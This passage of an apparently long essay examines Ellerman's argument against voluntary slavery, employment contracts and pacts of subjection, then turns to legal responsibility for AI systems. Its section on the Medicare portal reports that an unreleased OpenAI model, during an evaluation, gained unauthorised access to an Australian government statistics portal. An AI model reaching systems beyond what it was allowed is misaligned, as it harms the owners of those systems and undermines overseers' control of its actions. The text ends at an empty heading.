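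The weaker claim, that the law ought not to treat people as things, is a moral principle, so other moral reasons could in theory outweigh it. By contrast, no benefit could make an impossible transfer happen. Block can therefore ask whether the law should make an exception to the weaker claim for the father who sells himself to save his sick child. The father's case does not require that exception, because the rich man wants to command him and can do so without the law treating the father as a thing. Whether the law should enforce those commands after the father changes his mind is a question about consent, which can't be settled by pointing out that he remains responsible for his actions.

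## Whether the argument also rules out employment

Ellerman accepts that if his argument invalidates slavery contracts, it also invalidates ordinary employment contracts. On his account, a person cannot transfer responsible agency even for an afternoon, so his argument applies "as well for eight hours a day as for a lifetime of labour." Higher pay makes no difference, because the employee still does the work, whatever the wage.

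Ellerman (1992), in *Property and Contract in Economics*, argues that the real choice is between hiring people and letting them work jointly for themselves. He wants to abolish the employment contract itself, in government offices as well as private companies. Karl Marx, by contrast, complained that employers pay workers less than the value of what they produce, a problem that a large enough pay rise could in principle fix.

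In 1821 the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel tried to show that the argument does not rule out employment. He wrote that nobody can alienate his own personality, but that a person may let someone else use his abilities for a limited period. Hegel reasoned that the time limit keeps what the person sells separate from his life as a whole, and that if he sold all his time, he would make his personality another's property. Ellerman dismisses this as "mumbo-jumbo" and replies that a hired killer shares the guilt for a murder even if he has not sold his whole life.

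That is a good reply if Hegel meant that people can transfer agency in small amounts. But he may have been thinking of what the seller keeps. A clerk who goes home at six decides how to spend his evening, while A has to ask B. That difference matters even though both men remain responsible for what they do at work.

### Who owns the product

Imagine a company that makes chairs. One investor owns it, and ten workers, including a manager, do all the work. In a good year the company sells $1,000,000 worth of chairs. Timber, electricity and rent for the workshop and machines cost $600,000, and the workers earn $30,000 each.

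The company owns every chair the workers make, and it owes the suppliers their $600,000. Ellerman (2023), in *On the Employer-Employee Relationship*, points out that employees own none of the product and owe none of the costs. Their $300,000 in wages is one of the company's costs, like the timber. If they bargained their pay up to $40,000 each, the investor's profit would disappear, but her company would still own the chairs and owe the suppliers.

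Ellerman would make the ten workers the legal members of the company. Through the company, they would own the chairs, owe the $600,000 and divide whatever was left. The table compares the two arrangements in a good year and in a bad one, when sales fall to $800,000.

| | Employment | Worker-member firm |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chairs | The investor's company | The workers' company |
| Who owes the $600,000 | The investor's company | The workers' company |
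| Each worker's income, good year | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Each worker's income, bad year | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Investor's result, good year | $100,000 profit | None |
| Investor's result, bad year | $100,000 loss | None |

Membership would therefore cost the workers a third of their income in the bad year. They would still have a manager, but they would delegate his authority to him and could take it back, whereas an employer manages in her own name. Ellerman's model is Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain.

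Investors could still own workshops and machines and rent them to the workers. Ellerman thinks that both Marx and the defenders of capitalism wrongly assumed that whoever owns the machines also owns what people make with them. He thinks ownership of the product depends on whether the owner of the machines hires the workers or the workers rent the machines.

Ellerman prefers the worker-member firm because he thinks legal responsibility should follow factual responsibility. He quotes Friedrich von Wieser, an Austrian economist with legal training, who observed that a judge looks for the person responsible for a crime, even though that person needed instruments to commit it. Likewise, if ten people deliberately turn timber into chairs, Ellerman would assign them both the product and the costs.

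Another economist, Israel Kirzner, argued that the entrepreneur who hires everyone else is the responsible agent. Ellerman (2016) answers in *Reply to Commentaries* that Kirzner is describing who bears the legal liabilities, while the question is who in fact did the work. Under Ellerman's principle, an investor who also ran the workshop would be an eleventh member.

But the workers could earn exactly the same money without being employees. Suppose their company agreed in advance to sell all its chairs to the investor for $900,000. After paying the costs, the workers would have $300,000 to share in good years and bad, and the investor would take the gain or loss when she resold the chairs. Burczak (2021) explains in *David Ellerman's Neo-Abolitionism* that Ellerman has no objection to independent contractors, so Ellerman would presumably allow this deal. His objection to employment must therefore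 concern the employer's authority over the workers, or the law's treatment of their work as one more input, and not simply the fact that they get a fixed sum while someone else gets the profit.

### Whether labour can be sold apart from the worker

Carole Pateman similarly argues in *The Sexual Contract*, in a passage Ellerman quotes, that workers cannot separate their abilities or services from themselves as they could a piece of property. The Swedish social democrat Ernst Wigforss made the same observation in 1923 and concluded that control over labour power must include control over the worker. For example, an investor can use a chair maker's skill only if someone tells the chair maker what to make.

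A self-employed piano teacher cannot separate her skill from herself either, yet her pupils do not rule her. So a sale of labour is not invalid just because the labour cannot be separated from the person. Its validity depends on how much authority the buyer gets, which varies widely between jobs.

Hutcheson, Ellerman's main historical source, applied his test of whether people can effectually transfer a right and concluded that "our right to our goods and labours is naturally alienable." Ellerman replies that a theory can have "legs of its own" and go further than its author intended.

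That is fair, since Hutcheson could have misapplied his own test. But his example suggests what he meant by an effectual transfer. A landowner who hires a man to dig a ditch gets the ditch, even though the man still makes his own decisions, but a ruler who orders him to change his religion gets only a pretence of belief. If Hutcheson meant this kind of result, he applied his test to labour correctly, and Ellerman is using a stricter one.

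### The litmus test and Rawls

Ellerman proposes a "litmus test" for theories of justice. A theory should at least explain why self-sale, coverture and a people's surrender of its self-government are invalid despite full consent. It should also address whether hiring people is wrong. He imagines a philosopher who writes extensively about justice in a society where some people own others by contract, but who never questions this ownership. Ellerman thinks such silence would amount to a defence of slavery.

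Ellerman says that Rawls fails the test. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own place in society. The veil rules out enslaving one race, but Ellerman thinks it would allow a self-sale contract open to everyone.

Ellerman also cites a passage in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where Rawls calls the basic liberties inalienable and, "so to speak, beyond all price." Rawls then allows that some citizens may want to "circumscribe or alienate one or more of their basic liberties." Ellerman compares this with the way Locke, Montesquieu and Blackstone condemned an extreme form of slavery and then accepted a milder one.

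This is unfair to Rawls. Ellerman's quotation omits Rawls's examples of a citizen who promises to vote for a certain party and a believer who submits to a religious authority. Rawls sees nothing improper in such relationships, but he says the basic institutions of a just society do not enforce agreements to give up basic liberties. The citizen may break his promise in the polling booth, and the believer may leave his church. Rawls also counts the liberty of the person, which slavery violates, as a basic liberty. On his view, A may promise to obey B for life, but courts may not enforce the promise.

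So Rawls has a reason to reject self-sale, but it comes from the status of citizens as free and equal, not from facts about agency. He does less well on employment. Ellerman quotes him admitting that *A Theory of Justice* mostly leaves aside the claims of democracy in the workplace.

Rawls describes slaves as people whom the law does not count as sources of claims. Ellerman adds that this description also fits employees, because they have no claim on the product. But a chair maker, unlike a slave, can sue for unpaid wages or an injured hand. Whether Rawls should have questioned employment also depends on whether anything is inherently wrong with it, so the test cannot help prove that something is.

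### Refusing to enforce a contract and banning it

Many people will be surer that an ordinary job wrongs nobody than of any premise about legal fictions, so they can take Ellerman's conclusion as a refutation of his argument. Writing as Philmore, Ellerman had claimed that any decisive critique of voluntary slavery would also apply to employment, and in 2023 he called this "Philmore's Challenge." Someone who accepts this claim may reject employment because they are certain that slavery contracts are wrong, or may, like Philmore, accept slavery contracts because they are certain that employment is acceptable.

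Confidence in a familiar institution is weak evidence that it is legitimate, since many people once felt the same about coverture. A better reason to resist the conclusion comes from Frederick's reply that a contract can transfer a right to give orders without transferring agency, which works better for employees than for slaves. An employee can own a house, sue his boss and answer in court for his own acts, so it is hard to say that the law gives him the role of a thing. Ellerman can say so only about the employee's place in the firm's accounts.

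The economist Jamie Morgan, in comments Ellerman quotes, says the argument rests on a view of what it is to be a person, and that this view needs a clear defence. Ellerman agrees that moral philosophy requires such a defence, but says a social scientist only has to show that employment violates a principle its defenders profess. Knight, for example, claimed that competitive markets let people reap what they sow. Ellerman's approach may show that Knight was inconsistent, but Ellerman concedes that other defenders can say employees have the role of rented things "but that is OK." To justify banning employment, Ellerman would have to show that giving people this role is wrong.

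Burczak, who supports workplace democracy, objects instead that inalienability gives courts a reason not to enforce a promise of obedience, but no reason to forbid people to obey. In his example, his friend Rick agrees to install a roof under his orders. The police will not bring Rick back if he walks off, so nobody has forced him if he stays. Ellerman himself writes that his theory does not stop people from acting slavishly towards others if they want to. Burczak infers that it does not stop them from obeying an employer for a wage either, and that Barnett was therefore consistent in opposing forced work but not proposing to abolish employment.

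Ellerman could answer that courts do enforce one part of the contract, because they treat the chairs as the employer's property. If the ten workers sold the chairs and kept the money, they could go to prison. But this answer depends on the chairs rightfully belonging to the workers, who could have agreed in advance to sell them to the investor. The fact that people can't transfer their agency does not explain why the law should ban a different agreement with the same financial result.

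A ban on employment could also hurt the people it was meant to help. In earlier comments, Burczak imagined a roofing contractor who is not allowed to hire anyone, so he takes only the jobs he can do alone. The people he would have hired end up poorer. Ellerman compares them with the freed slaves who, without land or capital, became sharecroppers, often for their former masters. He thinks abolition has to come with wider reforms. He also notes that socialist Yugoslavia let small family businesses take on a few non-members, and that Mondragon's cooperatives now use some long-term temporary workers who are not members.

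The comparison with freed slaves persuades only people who already think employment is wrong in itself. Slaves gained their freedom even when they stayed poor, but the roofer's helpers could already quit.

In *Inalienable rights 2*, the blogger Lorenzo (2010) calls Ellerman's picture of the economy "very static." He asks how such firms would get started, and says that once property passes from the people who created it to others, ownership soon looks much as it does now. Ellerman can accept unequal ownership, because the owners of machines may rent them to workers. Starting a firm is a harder problem. Before the chair company has sold anything, its members must find money for timber and live without wages, and a lender may not trust ten people with no savings.

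### A narrower argument

A narrower argument could reject self-sale and permit employment if it relied on the right to quit. Employees also differ from A in other ways, including the limits on what an employer may order and their separate legal standing, but the right to quit matters most. Suppose a live-in servant must follow every order but may leave tomorrow, while a factory worker has regular hours, owns a house and can sue his employer, but the police will bring him back if he resigns. The factory worker is closer to being a slave, even though he has more rights in most respects.

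American law already gives most workers this protection, because courts will not order them to perform their contracts. Employers can sue for damages, but according to Krawiec and Oman, these often fall short of the real loss and are hard to collect.

The narrower argument would rest on the premise that one adult may direct another's work only while the other continues to consent. A slavery contract is meant to give B authority over A even after A withdraws his consent, so that part of the contract has no effect. An ordinary employment contract has no such term. Because this critique of self-sale does not apply to employment, it also answers Philmore's Challenge.

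But the premise is moral, and Block rejects it. He would ask why A's earlier decision can bind A to pay a debt but not to obey B. Dagan and Heller argue that contract law should respect the autonomy of a person's future self, which they use to explain why courts do not compel personal services. A debtor still decides where to live and how to earn the money, while A would have to leave those decisions to B. Hegel makes a similar point about how much of a life someone sells.

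The argument is a stronger reason against a lifetime of obedience than against one more week of work. Oman's *Specific Performance and the Thirteenth Amendment* argues that ordering someone to perform a service contract did not count as involuntary servitude when the amendment was adopted. Courts at the time considered how the contract began, how long it lasted and how much power the master had. A judge who followed those courts could order an actress to work the last week of a season, while a judge who required continuing consent would let her leave and make her pay damages. Either judge could reject a contract for lifetime obedience and still allow ordinary employment.

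A right to quit is worth less when leaving is expensive. Burczak cites the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who argue that employers secure obedience by monitoring workers, paying them more than they could earn elsewhere and threatening to dismiss them. If a chair maker earns $30,000 and his next best job pays $20,000, he may put up with a lot to keep the extra $10,000. Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* criticises abuses within employment. Ellerman's *Rethinking Libertarianism* (2018) contrasts her criticism with his own objection to the employment relationship itself. The narrower argument is compatible with Anderson's complaints and gives a reason to limit penalties and debts that trap people in their jobs.

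Members of worker-member firms would also need the right to leave. If the ten chair makers voted that none of them could ever leave, each would still own a share of the product and vote on every order, but a member who wanted to leave would be working against his will.

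## Consent to be governed without a say

Just as one person might agree to obey another for life, the people of a country might agree to obey a ruler they can never dismiss. Political writers call this a pact of subjection. The people transfer their right of self-government to the ruler, who then rules in his own name.

### From one person to a whole people

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius compared the two agreements in 1625. He wrote that Hebrew and Roman law let a man sell himself into slavery, and asked why a whole people should not give up all of its right to govern itself. In a translation that Ellerman quotes, Grotius says the people would do this for better government and "more certain protection," much as Philmore's worker sells his labour for security. Hobbes later described the best-known pact of this kind.

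Grotius's Roman example is doubtful, because the rule on self-sale was probably a penalty for fraud. But even if a man can enslave himself, it does not follow that a people can, because a man who sells himself binds only himself. Suppose an island has 1,000 adults, and 900 of them vote to give a governor permanent power. Their votes may bind them, but the other 100 voted against him. Nozick would let a person sell himself, but held that nobody may make that choice for someone else.

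Grotius could answer that a people acts as one body, like a company whose shareholders vote to sell it. But shareholders accept majority rule when they buy their shares, and those who lose the vote are still paid for them. Someone born on the island never agreed to let the majority decide who would rule her for life.

Now suppose that all 1,000 adults sign. Sixty years later, almost everyone on the island will have been a child or unborn when the pact was signed. The pact therefore needs unanimous consent to begin with, and it stops being based on consent as the signers die.

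A pact of subjection is in one respect easier to defend than A's contract, because a king who makes the laws and collects the taxes may still let his subjects choose their jobs and homes, while B makes those choices for A. Someone could therefore think A's contract void but see little wrong with a mild monarchy that everybody had accepted. An objection that also applies to the mild monarchy has to be about who holds the power rather than how hard life is under it.

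### Whether the Romans gave their power away or lent it

The medieval jurists who argued over *translatio* and *concessio* were interpreting a sentence by the Roman jurist Ulpian. Ulpian wrote that whatever pleases the emperor has the force of law, because the Roman people gave him all their power by a statute called the *lex regia*. The German legal historian Otto von Gierke traced the case for absolute monarchy to the view that the people had given up this power permanently, and the doctrine of popular sovereignty to the view that they had only lent it.

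According to the historian Quentin Skinner, whom Ellerman quotes, Thomas Aquinas held that a legitimate state needs the people's consent, but that the people always alienate their authority when they set up a ruler. Around 1310 Engelbert of Volkersdorf declared that all kingdoms had begun with a pact of subjection. Marsilius of Padua disagreed, writing in 1324 that citizens may entrust lawmaking to someone, but only "for a particular time" and under their own authority. The jurist Bartolus of Saxoferrato likewise held that rulers have only delegated power.

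Ellerman concludes that a government's legitimacy depends on whether people have delegated the power to govern them or alienated it. Consent is not a sufficient test, because people can consent to either. The power is delegated if the government rules in the name of the governed and they can recall it. By this test, a king is illegitimate if his subjects have given up the right to dismiss him, even if they all adore him.

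Ellerman is right that "the consent of the governed" does not distinguish a democracy from a popular autocracy. He rejects a people's giving up its right to govern itself for the same reason he rejects self-sale, which is that people cannot transfer responsible agency. That reason applies less well to a whole people. A king's subject still decides whether to obey each law, but so does a democratic citizen who voted against a law. The power to make laws for a country is not part of any one person's agency, so a majority could hand it to a king without anyone giving up their own judgement.

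A better argument for delegation concerns the people who never agreed. If the islanders elect their governor every four years, a girl who grows up there will get the same vote her grandparents had. Her candidate may lose every election, and nobody asked whether she accepted the system. But under the pact she would inherit her grandparents' governor and have no lawful way to remove him.

### People who never signed

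Few governments can produce an agreement that their people signed. Those who held that government rests on a pact therefore treated long-settled rule as a sign of tacit consent. In 1861 the American clergyman Samuel Seabury used the same idea to defend slavery, arguing that where slavery was a settled institution, one must assume that master and slave had agreed to it. He expected critics to laugh at the idea that a contract bound a runaway slave, so he asked them about the compact that bound them to their own society: "did you ever sign this compact?"

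Ellerman thinks Seabury's question is awkward for anyone who bases government on tacit consent, because they can disagree with Seabury only about the facts. But the facts are decisive, because a runaway has refused as plainly as anyone can, and someone who openly refuses cannot be presumed to agree. The same answer applies to a citizen who denounces her government but stays in the country. If tacit consent cannot bind the runaway, it cannot bind her, so even a democracy needs some other reason to enforce its laws against her.

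### Nozick's protective association

Nozick tried to justify a state that not everyone had joined. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, explains that Nozick was answering libertarian anarchists such as Rothbard and Roy Childs. In a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who favoured a minimal state, Childs considered a citizen who sets up a service that competes with the state's police. He argued that if the state closes the service down, the state is the first to use force, and if it lets the service compete, it has given up its monopoly and is no longer a state.

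Nozick's reply has three stages, as Warren divides it:

1. People who live without a state hire private agencies to protect their rights.
2. One agency, or an alliance of them, comes to dominate each area.
3. This dominant protective association stops outsiders from enforcing their rights against its clients by methods it does not trust. It compensates them by offering them its own protection, sometimes at a reduced price.

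Ellerman says that Nozick thereby accepts a pact of subjection, with the association as the sovereign. But the arrangement is closer to delegation, because the association's clients are buying a service. They hand over the enforcement of their rights so that the association will protect them, and nothing in the three stages obliges them to remain clients for life. A pact of subjection is also supposed to give the sovereign authority and its subjects a political obligation. Bader, in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state*, argues that Nozick's state can be justified in claiming a monopoly on force without either.

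Still, a client gains little by leaving once a single association dominates the area. He becomes an outsider, and the association decides how he may enforce his rights against its remaining clients. He can stop paying it, but he would have to move away to escape its power.

Ellerman would have done better to rely on Nozick's chapter on utopia, which he also quotes. If every adult in a country contracted out of the voluntary framework described there, they would make a pact of subjection, though it would not bind their children.

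Warren argues that if every adult in an area gives informed consent to a state, the state wrongs none of them. Their consent could then justify a state far more powerful than Nozick's, unless there are limits on what people can consent to. Warren leaves open whether they can consent to slavery. Nozick therefore needed his three stages only to show that a state could be legitimate even if some people refuse to consent.

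Suppose Ruth lives among the association's clients but has never joined. A client's cattle trample her crops, and she wants to hold her own hearing and seize a cow. The association does not trust a hearing run by her, so it stops her and offers to handle the case for free. According to Warren, Nozick seems to believe that because the association made this offer, nobody has violated Ruth's rights, even if she refuses it.

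Warren finds the principles behind this step highly dubious. Nozick admitted that he had not fully worked out his principle of compensation. He would also let the association ban a procedure merely because it had too little information to judge the procedure's reliability. Rothbard complained that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit." Warren also doubts the earlier stages, because several specialised firms might go on competing. Nozick therefore shows at most that one agency could come to dominate, not that it would.

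Warren is right that an offer Ruth rejects is not a substitute for her consent. But her neighbours could fairly complain if she decided their guilt by tossing a coin, and someone may be entitled to stop her to protect them, even if she accepts nothing in return. Warren infers that believers in natural rights should doubt that any state is justified. A reader who is less sure that Ruth has a natural right to judge her own disputes can infer instead that a government's legitimacy does not rest entirely on consent.

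### Private towns

Later in the book, Nozick denies that people have a right to a say in everything that affects them. If four men propose to the same woman, her decision affects all of them, but they do not get to vote on it. He then imagines someone starting a private town on land he acquired fairly. The residents, including those who "later remain there," would have no right to vote on its affairs unless the owner's rules gave them one.

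In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman presents this as a modern version of Grotius's idea. His charge fits this case better than it fits the protective association, because the owner governs in his own name and the residents cannot dismiss him. But Nozick thinks the residents never had a right to run someone else's land, just as hotel guests have no right to elect the manager, so he does not say that they transferred their self-government to the owner. On this view, the owner's power comes from his property, and the residents' consent matters mainly because it shows that nobody forced them to live there.

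The comparison with marriage is weak. A woman who rejects a suitor disappoints him, but she has no power over how he lives. The owner of a town, by contrast, could decide when the shops open, who may visit whom and which newspapers the residents may buy. People have a stronger claim to a say over someone who gives them orders than over someone whose choices merely affect them.

Nozick's phrase "later remain there" also covers a girl who grows up in the town. When she turns eighteen, she must either stay without a vote or leave her family and friends. In Nozick's story about people who sell shares in themselves, hardly anyone believes that the young consented by growing up on the corporation's territory. Nozick can answer that the town's owner does not need her consent because he owns the land. But that answer bases the town's rule over her on property rights rather than her agreement.

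Nozick sets one limit, requiring that the owner's acquisition of the land "did not and does not" violate the Lockean proviso. The proviso forbids, for example, buying up all the drinkable water. Ellerman obscures this by describing it as a rule of non-aggression. If private towns spread until no other land was left, their owners might violate the proviso even though each had bought his land fairly. It would be hard to tell when that point had come, and Nozick does not say that the residents would then be entitled to vote.

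### Próspera

Ellerman, in *Rights Inalienable even with consent*, extends his criticism to charter cities, which are new cities governed by a foreign agency or a company. Residents consent by moving in and are free to leave. He calls this a pact of subjection at the municipal level and complains that libertarians rarely object to it.

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, comes close to this description. According to *Próspera*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, a company registered in Delaware created it in 2017 with about $120 million, some of it from the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman. Honduran law at the time allowed special zones, known as ZEDEs from their Spanish initials, with wide powers to set their own rules, taxes and form of government.

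The newcomers clearly consented. In August 2026, la diaria reported the project's claim to have more than 1,700 residents from 40 countries.

It is less clear that Hondurans consented to the zones. *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, published by PeaceLink, an Italian campaigning website that opposes the zones, recounts how they became law. In October 2012, opponents of an earlier version won a Supreme Court case against it. That December, Congress removed four of the court's judges, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution to permit the present zones. In 2020, residents of Crawfish Rock, a village on Roatán, protested against Próspera, complaining that nobody had consulted them beforehand.

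The government appointed the members of the national committee that regulated the zones, so even a town council elected by the residents would have worked under officials the residents could not remove. Honduran citizens could influence the zones through national elections, but foreign residents could not vote in those elections.

The zones were a central issue in the elections of 2021 and 2025, as Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) notes. In 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had promised to abolish them, and Congress repealed the law in 2022. In 2025 they elected Nasry Asfura, from the conservative party of former president Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress when it created the zones. The 2021 vote shows that delegation allowed the public to replace the politicians who had approved the zones, although neither election was a referendum on Próspera.

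In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. The judges were unanimous, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, but they ruled only by eight to seven that the zones had been void from the start. They were applying the Honduran constitution, so the ruling does not show that a people can never alienate its power to govern.

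Próspera's position is still unsettled. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*, written two years after the ruling, reports that firms in the zones continue to operate without the legal regime that attracted them. In September 2026 the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing two people connected with Próspera of treason and usurping public functions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). They say one of the two swore in the other as a "civil prosecutor" whose duties included collecting taxes by force. The company says it is not a party to the case. It has proposed talks and promised to attract more than $1 billion in investment if it reaches an agreement with the government, and the state's chief lawyer says he is willing to listen.

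### What it costs to leave

Someone who accepts ordinary employment because workers can quit has a reason to accept Próspera too, at least for adults who moved there. An investor from Texas who dislikes the rules can sell up and go home. Ellerman would reject this defence, as he does for employment. Leaving a town is also usually harder than leaving a job, because a worker who resigns keeps his home and his neighbours. It is hardest for people who lived there before the zone arrived. If a zone expanded to take in Crawfish Rock, a fisherman there could avoid its rules only by leaving the place where he grew up, even though he never chose to move to a private town.

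Taking power back can also be expensive for a country. Próspera's investors have brought a claim against Honduras before an international arbitration centre. In April 2026, la diaria reported the claim as $10 billion, while La Prensa later put the possible cost at about $1.63 billion, or roughly $150 for every person in Honduras. The company's chief executive, Erick Brimen, argues that the zone law promised a transition of at least ten years and that international agreements preserve the investors' rights for at least fifty.

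Investors who spent money relying on a law may deserve compensation when the state repeals it. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer who defends the court's power to void the zones retroactively, told La Prensa that claims like Próspera's have some basis. He added that nobody had expropriated the firms' property and that the firms would have to prove their losses.

If the tribunal awards only what the investors lost, Honduras will be in much the same position as Philmore's seller, who may leave if he pays damages. But a fifty-year guarantee would also commit Hondurans who were not yet born when Congress passed the law. And if repeal cost more than the country could pay, Congress would still have the legal right to end the zones but could not use it.

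## Who answers for what an AI system does

Voters can dismiss an elected governor, and a resident can sue the company that runs a private town. Nobody can sue an AI system or send it to prison, so when a system causes harm, courts and legislatures have to decide which person or company will answer for it.

### A chatbot's wrong advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to another page of the website that explained this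 policy.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (Two slips in the tribunal's arithmetic seem to have left Moffatt C$20 short.)

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot." The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. As worded, Air Canada's argument would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers.

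Rivers found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to keep its information accurate. Because he held the airline liable for its own failure, unlike the florist who pays for her driver's accident, he did not need to decide whether a chatbot can do wrong. He also did not ask which employee had written or approved the answer. The decision settles the airline's legal liability but leaves open who, if anyone, was de facto responsible for the mistake.

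McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If an employee wrote the chatbot's answers in advance, the case was easy because the false statement had a human author, but a learning system can produce a statement that nobody wrote or expected.

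### California's rule on autonomous AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

Suppose a California landlord uses an AI agent to answer his tenants' messages. A tenant reports a smell of gas, the agent replies that it can wait until Monday, and an explosion injures her. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, the landlord cannot defend himself by saying that the agent chose its own reply. He keeps his other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and he can argue that the software company was at fault.

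The tenant still has to prove her case, because the new law removes one defence but doesn't make anyone liable for everything an AI system does. Under California's ordinary rule, as the California Legislature (2025) summarised it when considering the bill, people are liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care.

The foreseeability defence could allow the same excuse under another name. The landlord could not have predicted the exact message about Monday, but he could easily have predicted that an agent answering repair requests would sometimes mishandle an emergency. If courts require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, most operators will find the defence hard to use.

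### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have also ruled out making the AI system itself the defendant. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, stop them from owning property or managing companies, and place responsibility for the harm they cause on people and companies.

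There is a practical reason for such laws. If the landlord's agent were a legal person with $500 in its account, the landlord could tell the injured tenant to sue the agent. She might win but collect only $500. People already use companies with few assets to avoid debts, and an AI person would give them another way to do it.

Under these laws, AI systems can own nothing and owe nothing, which is roughly the position of slaves in civil matters under Southern law. Ellerman objected to slave law because slaves were in fact responsible agents. If today's AI systems are not, the law can treat them as instruments without any fiction. But a legislature cannot settle whether they are responsible agents by declaration, just as an Alabama court could not turn slaves into things. The statutes determine who pays, and legislatures would need to reconsider them if an AI system ever became able to answer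 for its actions.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) is meant to keep people able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, such as those banks use to judge whether someone should get a loan. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These requirements have not yet taken effect.

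Article 14 does not specify who compensates a person who wrongly loses a loan. A separate 2024 EU directive covers some injuries by treating software as a product, so its maker may have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was careful.

An overseer can have the power to intervene but little chance to use it. Suppose a bank clerk must approve or reject 400 of an AI system's decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each, and her manager complains when she falls behind. If she approves a bad decision, the record will show that a human made it, although she had no time to examine it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls.

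The clerk is de facto responsible for pressing the button. The managers who set her quota are responsible for making real oversight impossible, and a court that looked only at the last human in the chain would miss them. The Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the training, authority and support they need.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

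In 2026 OpenAI had to answer to a foreign parliament for its agents' actions. On 18 June one of its unreleased models, while looking up answers during an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident.

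A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon began by apologising for the company and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He also said that the breach should not have happened, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

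Kwon was apologising for both the access and the delay in reporting it, and people at OpenAI were responsible for these in different ways. The employees who knew about the breach and chose to wait were de facto responsible for the delay. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explains that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He agrees that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

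Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access. The company said its models "took actions we did not intend," and Kwon called the breach accidental. But people did decide to run an agent that could reach other organisations' websites, and they decided which precautions to take. They can be responsible for those decisions even if they never meant the agent to enter the portal.

Prosecuting anyone for what an AI agent did is difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, gives unauthorised access to restricted data as an example of an offence that might apply. He explains that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have the required intention or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had it, which is very hard if the agent acted in ways its operator neither directed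 nor foresaw. Companies usually become guilty through a guilty employee, and in this case there may not have been a guilty employee.

OpenAI has not faced charges. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the full report. It also announced a safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and it plans to bring legislation to parliament in 2027.

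One recommendation, described in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent." A company would commit it if a model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove criminal intent behind the agent's act. The company would answer for its own lack of precautions, much as Air Canada answered for its own carelessness. That fits the facts better than pretending someone at the company had intended the breach.

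The recommendation is only that departments explore such an offence, and the review likewise asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, the government has decided to introduce mandatory reporting. Until parliament passes a law, much depends on what companies do voluntarily. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and had reported a more recent incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

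### Albania's virtual minister

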